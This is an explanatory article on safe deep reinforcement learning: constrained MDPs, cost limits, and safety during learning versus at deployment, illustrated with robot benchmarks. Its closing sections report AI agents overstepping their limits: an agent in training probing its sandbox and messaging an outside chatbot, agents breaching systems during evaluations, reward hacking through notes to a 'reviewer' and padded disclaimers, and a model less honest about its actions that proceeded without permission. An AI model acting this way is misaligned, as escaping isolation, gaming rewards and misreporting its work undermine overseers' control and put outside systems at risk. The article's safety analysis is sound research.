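# Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning: Safety During Learning and How to Benchmark It

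## What are reinforcement learning, exploration and safety costs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future score, without being told which decisions were right. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Researchers have used this approach to beat professional players at Go and to control robots.

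Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which a wrong decision can break equipment or hurt people. Trial and error suits these tasks poorly because the agent learns what is harmful partly by doing it. The research has two separate aims: making the agent behave safely once it is trained, and making it behave safely while it is still learning.

### A robot, a goal and some danger areas

A common example in the literature is a small wheeled robot on a flat floor. One circle is the goal, and several others are danger areas. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes a simulated version of this robot as part of Safety Gym, a task suite from OpenAI. The robot has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. The danger areas are only markings, so the robot can drive straight through them.

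At each time step, the robot is in a state that includes its position and speed and the locations of the goal and the danger areas. The agent picks an action, here a number between −1 and +1 for each driven wheel. The simulator then moves the robot to its next state and gives the agent a reward, with one bonus for getting closer to the goal and another for reaching it. Once the robot reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. An episode is one run from start to finish, which lasts 1,000 steps in the experiments of Ray and colleagues. Every episode starts with a new random layout, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

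The policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Because the layout changes, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and the agent therefore tries to maximise the average, or expected, return:

J_r(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps in the episode, and E is the average over everything random. Murphy (2024) states the agent's goal the same way in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. Some papers instead sum rewards over infinitely many steps and give later rewards less weight, which mainly changes the algebra.

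This model of a task is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This is a simplification, because a real robot has sensor readings rather than the full state. Murphy treats the case where the two are the same as a special case.

### What the neural network adds, and why the agent must explore

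If the floor had a hundred squares and the robot had four possible moves, the agent could store its policy in a table with one row per square. A table doesn't work in Safety Gym because the robot's sensor readings are continuous and almost never repeat exactly. The agent instead uses a neural network, which takes the readings as input and outputs the wheel settings. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which change as the agent learns. Similar readings tend to produce similar actions, so what the agent learns in one layout carries over to new ones.

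*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, separates policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy itself, from value-based methods, in which the network estimates how much return each choice will bring and the robot acts on those estimates. With either method, a change to the weights that improves the robot's driving in one corner of the floor can alter its driving in another corner where it was already safe. Learning is also slow. Ray and colleagues trained the wheeled robot for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes.

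At the start, the weights are random and the agent has no information about goals or danger areas, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. A robot that always repeated the best actions it had found so far would settle on the first tolerable route and never find a better one. A simple remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. With ε at 0.05, a robot takes about 50 random actions in a 1,000-step episode, and some of them may happen at the edge of a danger area.

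Harm can also come several steps after the action that caused it. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) simulated a simplified gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums. At each step the agent lowers, keeps or raises the fuel level. More fuel brings more reward, but heavy humming damages the turbine. Any step with a reward below −1 counts as damage. Above a very low floor, each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, so the humming grows whenever that level is above one half.

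Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 2. The simulation's formulas give this state a reward of about 3.1, which is high for this turbine, but no sequence of actions can now save the turbine. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step, the humming climbs to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4, and on the fourth step the reward falls to about −3.1. The rewards start to drop only after it is too late to prevent the failure. An agent that explores at random will eventually reach such states, which is why Hans and colleagues class random and ε-greedy exploration as unsafe.

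### Three ways of using experience

Agents differ in how they use experience. This choice affects safety because something can go wrong on any step an agent takes in the real environment.

In on-policy learning, the agent improves the same policy it acts with. The robot drives for a batch of episodes, then the algorithm works out which actions turned out better than usual and adjusts the network to make them more likely. It then discards the batch, because the data came from the old policy. In the OpenAI experiments, a batch for the wheeled robot held 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so a full training run used about 333 batches. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used on-policy method. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) acknowledge that on-policy methods have relatively low sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of interaction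 to reach a given performance, but defend them because they are easy to analyse and give strong baselines.

Off-policy learning does not require the data to come from the current policy. The agent stores its steps in a memory called the replay buffer and reuses them many times. A robot that drove into a danger area in its first episode can still learn from that mistake thousands of episodes later. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this more effective reuse of experience as the main benefit of separating the policy that acts from the policy the agent is learning.

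On-policy and off-policy methods of this sort are model-free, meaning the agent learns what to do without learning how its environment works. In model-based learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it can practise on these predictions without moving the real robot. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate their method with a car that must reach a goal while avoiding tyres on the ground. The algorithm keeps several candidate models of how the car moves, each plausible given the data so far. It simulates each new policy in every candidate and looks for one that stays within the safety limit in all of them, with some margin. As more data comes in, the candidates become more alike and the car can take bolder routes. However, small errors in a model's predictions add up over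 a long simulated drive, and Milosevic and colleagues note that learning a model is not always feasible.

### Costs and the constrained Markov decision process

A robot that cuts through a danger area on its way to the goal collects the same reward as one that reaches the goal by a clean route of equal length. Safety Gym therefore gives the agent a second number at every step, the cost, which by default is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return:

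J_c(π) = E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T]

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with at least one such cost and a cost limit d. The task is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The standard reference is a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. A person chooses the limit d. Ray and colleagues set it at 25, which lets the robot spend an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps, or 2.5 per cent, in danger areas. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit. Costs can also apply outside robotics. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of an industrial process that must not exceed a maximum temperature.

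This invented example shows how the limit works. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each goal the robot reaches and a cost of 1 for each step the robot takes in a danger area. The agent can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Expected return J_r | Expected cost J_c | Within d = 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight at each goal | 20 | 80 | No |
| Take short detours | 14 | 20 | Yes |
| Take wide detours | 9 | 2 | Yes |
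| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Driving straight has the highest return but exceeds the limit, so the best choice within the limit is short detours, with a return of 14. Staying safe means reaching six fewer goals. At a limit of 10, the best choice would be wide detours, and at a limit of 100, the robot could drive straight.

A designer could replace the limit with a penalty, subtracting λ from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right λ is hard to choose before training. In the example, the agent chooses short detours only if λ lies between 0.1 and about 0.28. With λ at 0.05 it drives straight through the danger areas (20 − 4 = 16, against 14 − 1 = 13), with λ at 0.5 it takes wide detours, and with λ at 5 it stays parked. The table shows the designer which range works, but such a table isn't available before training. Ray and colleagues make this one of their main arguments for constraints,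 because nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety requirement they have in mind, and a bad guess produces either an unsafe agent or one that learns nothing. People can state a limit directly, in the units of the harm.

However, the limit applies only to the average cost. A robot could, for example, drive straight in a random one out of twelve episodes and take short detours in the rest. Its expected cost is exactly 25 and its expected return is 14.5, so the CMDP ranks it above the robot that always takes short detours, even though its straight-driving episodes have an expected cost of 80. The process-engineering survey notes that the CMDP gives only statistical guarantees of safety. Stricter requirements exist, such as keeping the robot out of danger for a whole episode with high probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers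 both these requirements and the expected-cost limit in one framework.

A more basic objection is that someone still has to write the cost function. If the designer forgets to include a hazard, the agent can meet every limit and still do damage, and critics have said that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that costs can be wrong, but reply that an agent could learn a cost function from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward function. They also conjecture, without testing it, that a cost should carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

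### Where the problem came from

Research on risk in reinforcement learning goes back at least to the 1990s, but Hans and colleagues at Siemens found that earlier methods either assumed a known system or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. Their 2008 paper, written with a real plant in mind, defined safe exploration as a problem of its own. It proposed a learned estimate of how dangerous each action is and a fallback policy to bring the system back from a critical state. They still defined safety in terms of the reward, treating damage as a reward below a threshold. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical problems in AI safety, giving the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They thought it was arguably the most studied of the five, doubted that designers could hard-code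 protection against every failure in a complex setting such as a power grid, and called for a broad set of test environments with different pitfalls. The OpenAI paper of 2019, which Dario Amodei co-wrote, supplied one such set and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism, with safety expressed as a separate cost. Much of the field has followed it, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* still calls the expected-cost version the standard formulation. The 2019 paper also pointed out that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a way to keep an agent within the limit while it explores, or to measure how well the agent did so.

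## How does safety during learning differ from safety at deployment?

An agent in training runs a long sequence of policies, because every update to the network's weights produces a new one. Call these policies π_1, π_2 and so on up to π_N, the one that people put to use once training is over. For the wheeled robot in the OpenAI experiments, which drives 30 episodes with each policy, N is about 333. With the expected cost J_c and the cost limit d of a CMDP, the two demands are:

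Safety at deployment: J_c(π_N) ≤ d

Safety during learning: J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n = 1, 2, …, N

Safety at deployment concerns a single policy, whereas safety during learning also covers early policies that are too clumsy to deploy, because the robot has to run them to get the data it learns from.

A policy here means the behaviour the robot carries out, including random exploratory actions. An agent with ε-greedy exploration might be safe whenever it follows its best estimates but still drive into a danger area when it takes a random action. A designer can switch off the random actions before deployment, but not while the agent still needs them to learn.

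### Meeting one demand and failing the other

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wheeled robot's first 100 policies each have an expected cost of 60 per episode and all later ones 20. With the limit at 25, the final policy is safe to deploy. But the robot has already driven 3,000 episodes under the first 100 policies and spent about 180,000 steps in danger areas, when the limit would have allowed 75,000. If each of those steps damages something, the damage remains even though the final policy is safe.

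A well-chosen penalty would not solve this. Ray and colleagues point out that even when a fixed penalty makes the best policy safe, it does not keep the agent safe during learning. The penalty determines which policy is best, but the agent starts with a policy far from that one.

Safety during learning guarantees safety at deployment if the robot runs the final policy, π_N, under the same conditions as in training, because π_N is one of the policies that had to be safe. The guarantee no longer holds if the policy or the conditions change. Suppose a robot trains on a dry floor and learns to brake just short of each danger area. All of its policies, from first to last, have an expected cost below 20, which meets the limit. In use, the floor is wet, so the robot slides over the edges, and the same policy now has an expected cost of 45, which exceeds the limit.

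García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this kind of failure for agents that learn a model of their environment. The model may be wrong because the data were noisy or scarce, or because conditions change while a policy is running, and in a physical system such errors can be fatal. One remedy they describe is to consider a whole set P of possible environments and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them:

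maximise, over all policies π, the smallest J_r(π, p) for any p in P

The same idea works for costs if the designer requires J_c(π, p) ≤ d for every p in P. This constraint would rule out the late-braking policy if P included a wet floor, but someone has to anticipate that condition to include it.

Safety can also differ between training and deployment because the robot loses help it had in training, such as a safety filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) find that some existing methods fall short during training and others at deployment. Prominent methods that solve a CMDP by adjusting a penalty during training eventually produce a safe policy, but they don't guarantee that the earlier policies are safe. Some methods that plan around or override dangerous actions keep the agent safe during training but never teach it to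 be safe without that help.

### The definition of García and Fernández

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints during the ...". The definition therefore covers safety during learning, at deployment, or both, and in each case the requirement can be reasonable performance, respect for safety constraints, or both.

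Under this definition, researchers can therefore describe their work as safe reinforcement learning whether their robot crashes 500 times in training and never again, or never crashes in training but has no guarantee of safety afterwards. The definition also describes problems in which safety is important, without setting a standard that a method has to meet.

In their survey, García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. They observe that most methods of the first kind are designed to produce a safe policy at the end of learning, with little attention to safe exploration. One of their examples is a 2005 method by Geibel and Wysotzki, in which the agent weighs its return against the probability of ending in an error state. To estimate that probability, the agent has to visit error states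 repeatedly. The survey's examples of error states are helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

The phrase "reasonable system performance" also covers methods that treat a fall in return as the danger. For example, a company with a fairly good policy might want to improve it by exploring, without ever letting the expected return drop below some floor. Ray and colleagues reject return-based definitions of safety because such definitions mix up how well the agent does its task with how much harm it causes. For instance, a robot that stops collecting goals has low returns but may not be hurting anyone.

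Some later authors state the requirement more strictly. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a task suite from Eindhoven University of Technology, cites the 2015 survey for the view that agents need to meet safety requirements during both learning and deployment. However, its main comparison covers only final policies, and the training results are in an appendix.

### What "safe" can mean within each demand

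Both demands above limit the expected total cost. Either could use a different requirement, and the choice matters a lot. Another invented robot has a fixed policy and episodes of 1,000 steps. In 100 typical episodes, it stays out of danger areas in 52, spends 10 steps in them in 40, and spends 200 steps circling inside one in the other 8. K denotes the total cost of an episode.

| Requirement | Level chosen | This robot | Met? |
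|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost: E[K] ≤ d | d = 25 | 20 | Yes |
| Chance constraint: P(K ≥ 25) ≤ δ | δ = 0.10 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Chance constraint, stricter level | δ = 0.05 | 0.08 | No |
| Conditional value at risk: average K in the worst 5% of episodes ≤ d | d = 25 | 200 | No |
| Per-state limit: expected cost of the next action ≤ 0.1 in every state visited | 0.1 | 1 inside a danger area | No |
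| Never any violation: P(K > 0) = 0 | 0 | 0.48 | No |

A robot that spent exactly 20 steps in danger areas in every episode would have the same expected cost. It would also meet both chance constraints and the limit on conditional value at risk, because it would have no bad episodes. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected cost mainly because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

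A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes happen but not how bad they are. If the eight long episodes each had a cost of 900 instead of 200, P(K ≥ 25) would still be 0.08, but the expected cost would rise to 76 and exceed the expected-cost limit.

Conditional value at risk looks at the bad episodes themselves. Eckel and colleagues give the standard definition in two steps. With F(x) the probability that K is at most x, the value at risk at level α is

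VaR_α(K) = F⁻¹(1 − α)

and the conditional value at risk is the average cost of the episodes that reach it:

CVaR_α(K) = E[K | K ≥ VaR_α(K)]

For this robot with α = 0.05, F reaches 0.92 at a cost of 10 and 0.95 only at a cost of 200, so the value at risk and the conditional value at risk are both 200.

The per-state limit applies at each moment instead of over an episode, so the robot cannot make up for a dangerous stretch by driving carefully later. In the middle of a danger area, no policy can meet the limit of 0.1, because every action there brings a cost of 1. The robot can only satisfy the limit by never getting into that position, which makes this version almost as strict as forbidding violations altogether. The limit would be less strict if the cost rose gradually towards a hazard.

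Some of these requirements overlap, because a limit on expected cost can be a strict requirement if the designer chooses the cost for that purpose. Wagener and colleagues want the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to stay below δ, where an unsafe state is one the agent cannot leave, such as a two-legged robot lying on the ground. They show that this problem is equivalent to an ordinary CMDP. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 on first entering an unsafe state and 0 afterwards, its expected total cost is the probability of failure, and the cost limit is δ. Their version gives later steps less weight, but the argument is the same.

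None of the whole-episode requirements depends on the order of events. Eckel and colleagues draw two paths with similar total costs along the edge of a forbidden zone. The agent stays in the zone for eight steps in a row on one path and for at most three in a row on the other. They argue that the long stay is more harmful and less useful for learning, because the agent learns where the boundary is by staying near it.

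Older work often measured risk by the variance of the return. García and Fernández repeat a counterexample from Geibel and Wysotzki in which an agent moves on a grid, earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode if it enters an error state. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, because its returns are consistently low.

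### Counting over a whole training run

An accident risk that seems acceptable for one episode can be too high for a whole training run. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, independently of the others, which most people would call safe for a single episode. If the wheeled robot trains for 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finishing without an accident, the robot would need an accident probability of at most about 1 in 195,000 per episode.

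The policies also vary between training runs with different seeds, because each π_n is learned from data that the earlier policies happened to collect. "J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n" might therefore mean that the limit holds on average over many runs, or that one run has a high probability of staying within it from beginning to end. A plant with a single turbine needs the second guarantee, because an average over ten seeds can be below the limit even when three of the runs went far above it.

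### Safety as the ability to go back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety without a cost function. They observe that most exploration algorithms assume an ergodic environment, where some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for many of the machines people would like to train. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot get back into the air by itself.

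Their definition asks whether the agent could still get home. The agent leaves a home state s_0 and explores. At some time T someone calls it back, perhaps because fuel is running low. The exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy π_r such that

P(the agent reaches s_0 by following π_r from its state at time T) ≥ p

Moldovan and Abbeel call this level δ. Unlike the δ of a chance constraint, it is high when the policy is safe. They don't require certainty, because nearly every real system has some small chance of being broken by an unlucky sequence of events.

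The probability covers the agent's uncertainty about its environment as well as bad luck. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the agent knows for certain that it can return from a state but does not know which of two routes leads back. They count entering that state as unsafe, because one return policy has to work for both possibilities. In another example, a policy looks safe if the agent plans with the average of two possible environments but is unsafe because only one of them can be real. They criticise Hans and colleagues' 2008 gas-turbine method for basing its assessment of danger on a best estimate and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is.

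They also argue against defining safety by a list of safe states. In one small example, a safe policy and an unsafe policy share the same opening action and pass through the same state. The safe policy can return with probability 0.8, while the unsafe one is certain to end in a trap. Nobody can label the shared state safe or unsafe, because the outcome depends on what the agent does there and how often. Both demands at the start of this section therefore concern policies, not states.

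Moldovan and Abbeel prove that under this definition, even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. This guarantees safety at the chosen level, but the agent may explore less than it safely could. They ran the algorithm on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares, far smaller than the tasks of deep reinforcement learning.

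A more basic objection is that reversible and harmless are different things. Ray and colleagues, who credit the point to a 2014 paper by Pecka and Svoboda, accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A robot that glues parts together, bakes bread or delivers a parcel to someone who keeps it cannot undo its work, and should not. The definition also permits some harm. The danger areas in Safety Gym are markings that the wheeled robot can always drive out of, so driving through all of them counts as safe under this definition. So would bumping into people and moving on, if the state recorded only the robot's own position.

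What an agent can undo also depends on the help available. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* considers a helicopter that cannot recover on its own but that a person can pick up and repair. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models this by letting the agent ask for human help a limited number of times. With enough help available, the agent can recover from states it could not otherwise escape, though each recovery uses up some of that help.

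### A humanoid under a speed limit

The CRAX experiments of June 2026 include a clear case where safety during learning differs from safety at deployment. In the Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, set at 1.41 metres per second at the easiest level. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Plain PPO, which ignores costs, finished with an average cost of 1,153.

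For four constrained methods, Tomilin and colleagues also examined the cost over the whole of training:

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Went above 25 during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four algorithms met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, which their final costs don't show. P3O was the worst, overshooting the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode over the run, which is more than the limit itself.

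The three methods that exceeded the cost limit all subtract a penalty for cost and raise the penalty when the cost is too high. In these experiments, PPOLag's penalty started at zero and P3O's close to zero, so they barely penalized the agent for speeding until it had already been going too fast. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, stayed within the cost limit throughout, but its reward was less than a tenth of PPOLag's. This is weak evidence that FOCOPS explores safely, because a humanoid that barely learns to walk is unlikely to exceed a speed limit.

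The result covers four methods on one task. Two other constrained methods in the study, CRPO and PPOSauté, finished above the limit on Humanoid Velocity, with final costs of 29.0 and 480.5, so they failed at deployment too. The gap between safety during learning and safety at deployment also varies by task. On Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, none of the four methods ever exceeded the limit of 25, but even plain PPO ended within it, so those tasks barely test safety at this level. On Point Push and Point Circle, where an agent moves around an arena, all four noticeably exceeded the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

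### When learning does not stop

The two demands are easy to separate when training has an end. Wagener and colleagues, for example, give their agent a training budget, such as a maximum number of steps or of unsafe episodes. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns a policy and learning stops. Some agents go on learning after people have put them to use, and for them there is no final policy π_N. Every policy is in use, and every policy is also a step in training. The requirement becomes

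J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n = 1, 2, 3, … with no last n

where J_c is the expected cost under whatever conditions hold at the time.

With a frozen policy, the robot on the wet floor would keep sliding into danger areas while the floor stayed wet. If it kept learning, it could start braking earlier, but it would have to drive on the wet floor to find out how much earlier, and each change to the network could make it drive worse elsewhere. A safety test before deployment would be weak evidence about the safety of the policy it was running a month later, so the designer would need some assurance about the updates as well as the policy.

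Requirements that allow a small chance of failure also need restating for an agent that never stops learning. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per episode, an accident is almost certain within 100,000 episodes, and such an agent will eventually run that many. "Probably no accident during training" has no clear meaning if training has no end, but a limit per month or per thousand hours still does. Moldovan and Abbeel's recall test carries over more easily because it only checks whether the agent could get home if someone called it back now.

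Ray and colleagues recommend judging constraint satisfaction during exploration on all of the agent's actual experience rather than on separate test episodes. If the agent is trained before it is deployed, this measures safety during learning, and safety at deployment must be tested separately. The same measurement covers both when an agent keeps learning throughout deployment.

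## When does learning itself have real consequences?

If the wheeled robot exists only in a simulator, it can spend 180,000 steps in danger areas without damaging anything. This suggests that the problem of safety during learning can easily be avoided by training in a simulator, testing the finished policy and deploying only that policy. Ray and colleagues agreed with much of this in 2019, writing that simulators had enabled most of reinforcement learning's successes and that exploration is usually not a concern when all training happens in one.

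Simulators also save time. The humanoid in the CRAX experiments trained for 500 million steps. A physical humanoid making 50 decisions a second would need about 116 days of continuous movement to match that, and more than three years to complete the runs for all ten seeds.

A simulator can also put the robot back at its starting point at any moment. Some methods for safe exploration depend on similar interventions, which are possible in a simulator but not with a helicopter in flight. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 2017 method needs someone to reset the system by hand at every time step, and that a 2023 method needs an emergency stop that can in effect freeze time in any state.

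Training in simulation avoids the real consequences of learning if the simulator is accurate enough, the policy stays fixed after training, and nothing the agent does during training reaches the real world, but each of these conditions can fail.

### How wrong can the simulator be?

Wendl and colleagues describe the real system by an unknown function f, which gives the next state apart from some random noise:

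s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + noise

Here s_t is the state and a_t the action at step t. A simulator supplies an approximation of f, written μ_0. The designer also needs a limit u on how far the simulator can be from the truth:

|f(s, a) − μ_0(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a) for every state s and action a

The robot might face any system that fits this description, so a cautious designer looks for a policy that meets the cost limit in all of them. García and Fernández describe this worst-case approach. If u is correct, the policy is safe on the real robot from its first step, and the designer achieves safety at deployment without any real accidents.

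But the policy may be much more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated robot needs 30 centimetres to stop and the simulator could be wrong by up to 20. The cautious policy has to keep 50 centimetres away from every danger area, so it can't use an 80-centimetre passage between two of them. If the real stopping distance is 32 centimetres, the robot could drive safely down the middle of the passage, 40 centimetres from either side. To find this out, somebody has to let the robot brake on the real floor, because more simulated practice can't reveal how far it takes to stop there.

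Wendl and colleagues therefore treat a policy from a simulator as a safe starting point for further learning on the real system. But if the designer sets u too low, perhaps because nobody tested a wet floor, the policy can exceed the cost limit in the real world even though it met the limit in every simulated one.

### People, complex systems and the 2019 prediction

For some tasks, nobody can build a good simulator. To train a robot in simulation to work beside people, a designer would need a model of how people react to it, including when it startles them. Ray and colleagues list other cases in which reinforcement learning might do harm: an AI system that manages a power grid could damage critical infrastructure, a question-answering system could give false advice in a medical emergency, and a recommender system could show users psychologically harmful material. To represent the harm in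 the last two cases, a simulator would have to model a person's body or mind.

In November 2019, Ray and colleagues predicted that such difficulties would cause a shift towards training agents directly in the real world, mainly for tasks centred on people and for very complex systems. They acknowledged that better techniques for transferring policies from simulators to reality might reduce the problem.

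The need to adapt after deployment is another reason to learn in the real world, even if the simulator was good when training ended. The robot on the wet floor, for example, can only learn to brake earlier by driving there.

For physical machines, research on safe exploration still relies heavily on simulators. Tomilin and colleagues ran the CRAX comparison entirely in simulation. Hans and colleagues tested their 2008 method on simulated gas turbines. Wendl and colleagues compared their method with others on established benchmarks, including Safety Gym, and then confirmed it on hardware. There, a cautious policy takes over when the learning policy's next action looks too risky.

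Researchers have successfully used safe Bayesian optimisation in the real world for longer. It tries settings one at a time and avoids those likely to break a safety limit. Wendl and colleagues note that this approach is limited to a few parameters and typically ignores how one decision affects the next. It can tune a controller that already works, but a deep reinforcement learning agent has to learn the many parameters of a neural network. In this research, learning in the real world has so far followed simulation rather than replaced it.

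### Agents that act on real computers

The prediction came closer to the truth for language models, which Ray and colleagues mentioned only in passing. A language model is a neural network that produces text. A language-model agent can also use tools, which let it run code, search for information or operate other software. Reinforcement learning can train such an agent much as it trains a robot. The state is the text so far, an action is more text or the use of a tool, and a grader rewards the agent for completing its task.

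The simulated wheeled robot cannot hit anyone because its actions move nothing in the physical world. A language-model agent in training, however, runs real commands on real computers. Developers place it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and its mistakes are harmless only because of that isolation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted its most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine a capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

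Several incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in this isolation or in the training itself. Some happened during training and others during evaluation, when the model was not learning and developers or outside testers were measuring what it could do.

| 2026 | Developer | Stage | What happened | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training | A model showed signs of cheating to earn reward | Discarded three days of training |
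| July | OpenAI | Evaluation | Agents breached the AI company Hugging Face | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| Reported 30 July | Anthropic | Evaluation | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents | Paused external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Stopped the run, then paused other work with its most capable models |

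The July incidents happened in evaluations, so they are not examples of harm during learning. They still affected training because the developers used similar models and safeguards for training and evaluation. OpenAI's two-week pause covered its latest models intended for deployment, and the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It slowed down partly because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

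OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain capability. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, a kind of safety expense that training a robot in a simulator does not involve.

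### The September training run

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was assigned to find obscure information without access to the internet. Its searches failed, so it probed its restrictions and eventually reached a public chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with the task. The automatic shut-off did not trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was five times as long as the period OpenAI had set out for such alerts in August.

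Nineteen messages to a chatbot probably did little or no damage. The incident mattered because OpenAI had assessed the run on the assumption that the agent had no access to the live internet. The company stopped the run and later paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested its defences with further staged attacks.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI agents searching US federal websites went beyond what people had asked of them. OpenAI, however, linked the pause to the September run. Condon also reported that this was the company's second pause in three months, and that the company expected to need more as AI develops.

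IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also reports that the reward signal in the run already penalised this behaviour. This fits Ray and colleagues' point that a penalty does not keep an agent safe while it is learning.

A separate problem, concerning safety at deployment, came to light the week after the pause. OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports recounted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI said Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Withholding it protected the public from a finished policy, unlike the September pause, which dealt with a policy that was still changing.

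The outcome is almost the reverse of the 2019 prediction. In November, OpenAI concluded that the responsible approach is to train its most advanced models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, than it does later. In effect, OpenAI is trying to restore the conditions that make simulators safe. If it succeeds, the gap between simulator and reality will return at deployment, when an agent trained only on stored material first encounters the live internet.

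### Harm that training leaves behind

Learning can also go wrong through reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two signs of this in February, when Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview. The model addressed notes to a "reviewer" even on tasks that never mentioned one, and it added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training.

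This remedy works because developers can restore a neural network's weights exactly. It fits well with Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of safety as the ability to go back. But restoring the weights does not undo what the agent did outside its sandbox while learning, such as sending a message, and developers cannot always reverse those actions by other means.

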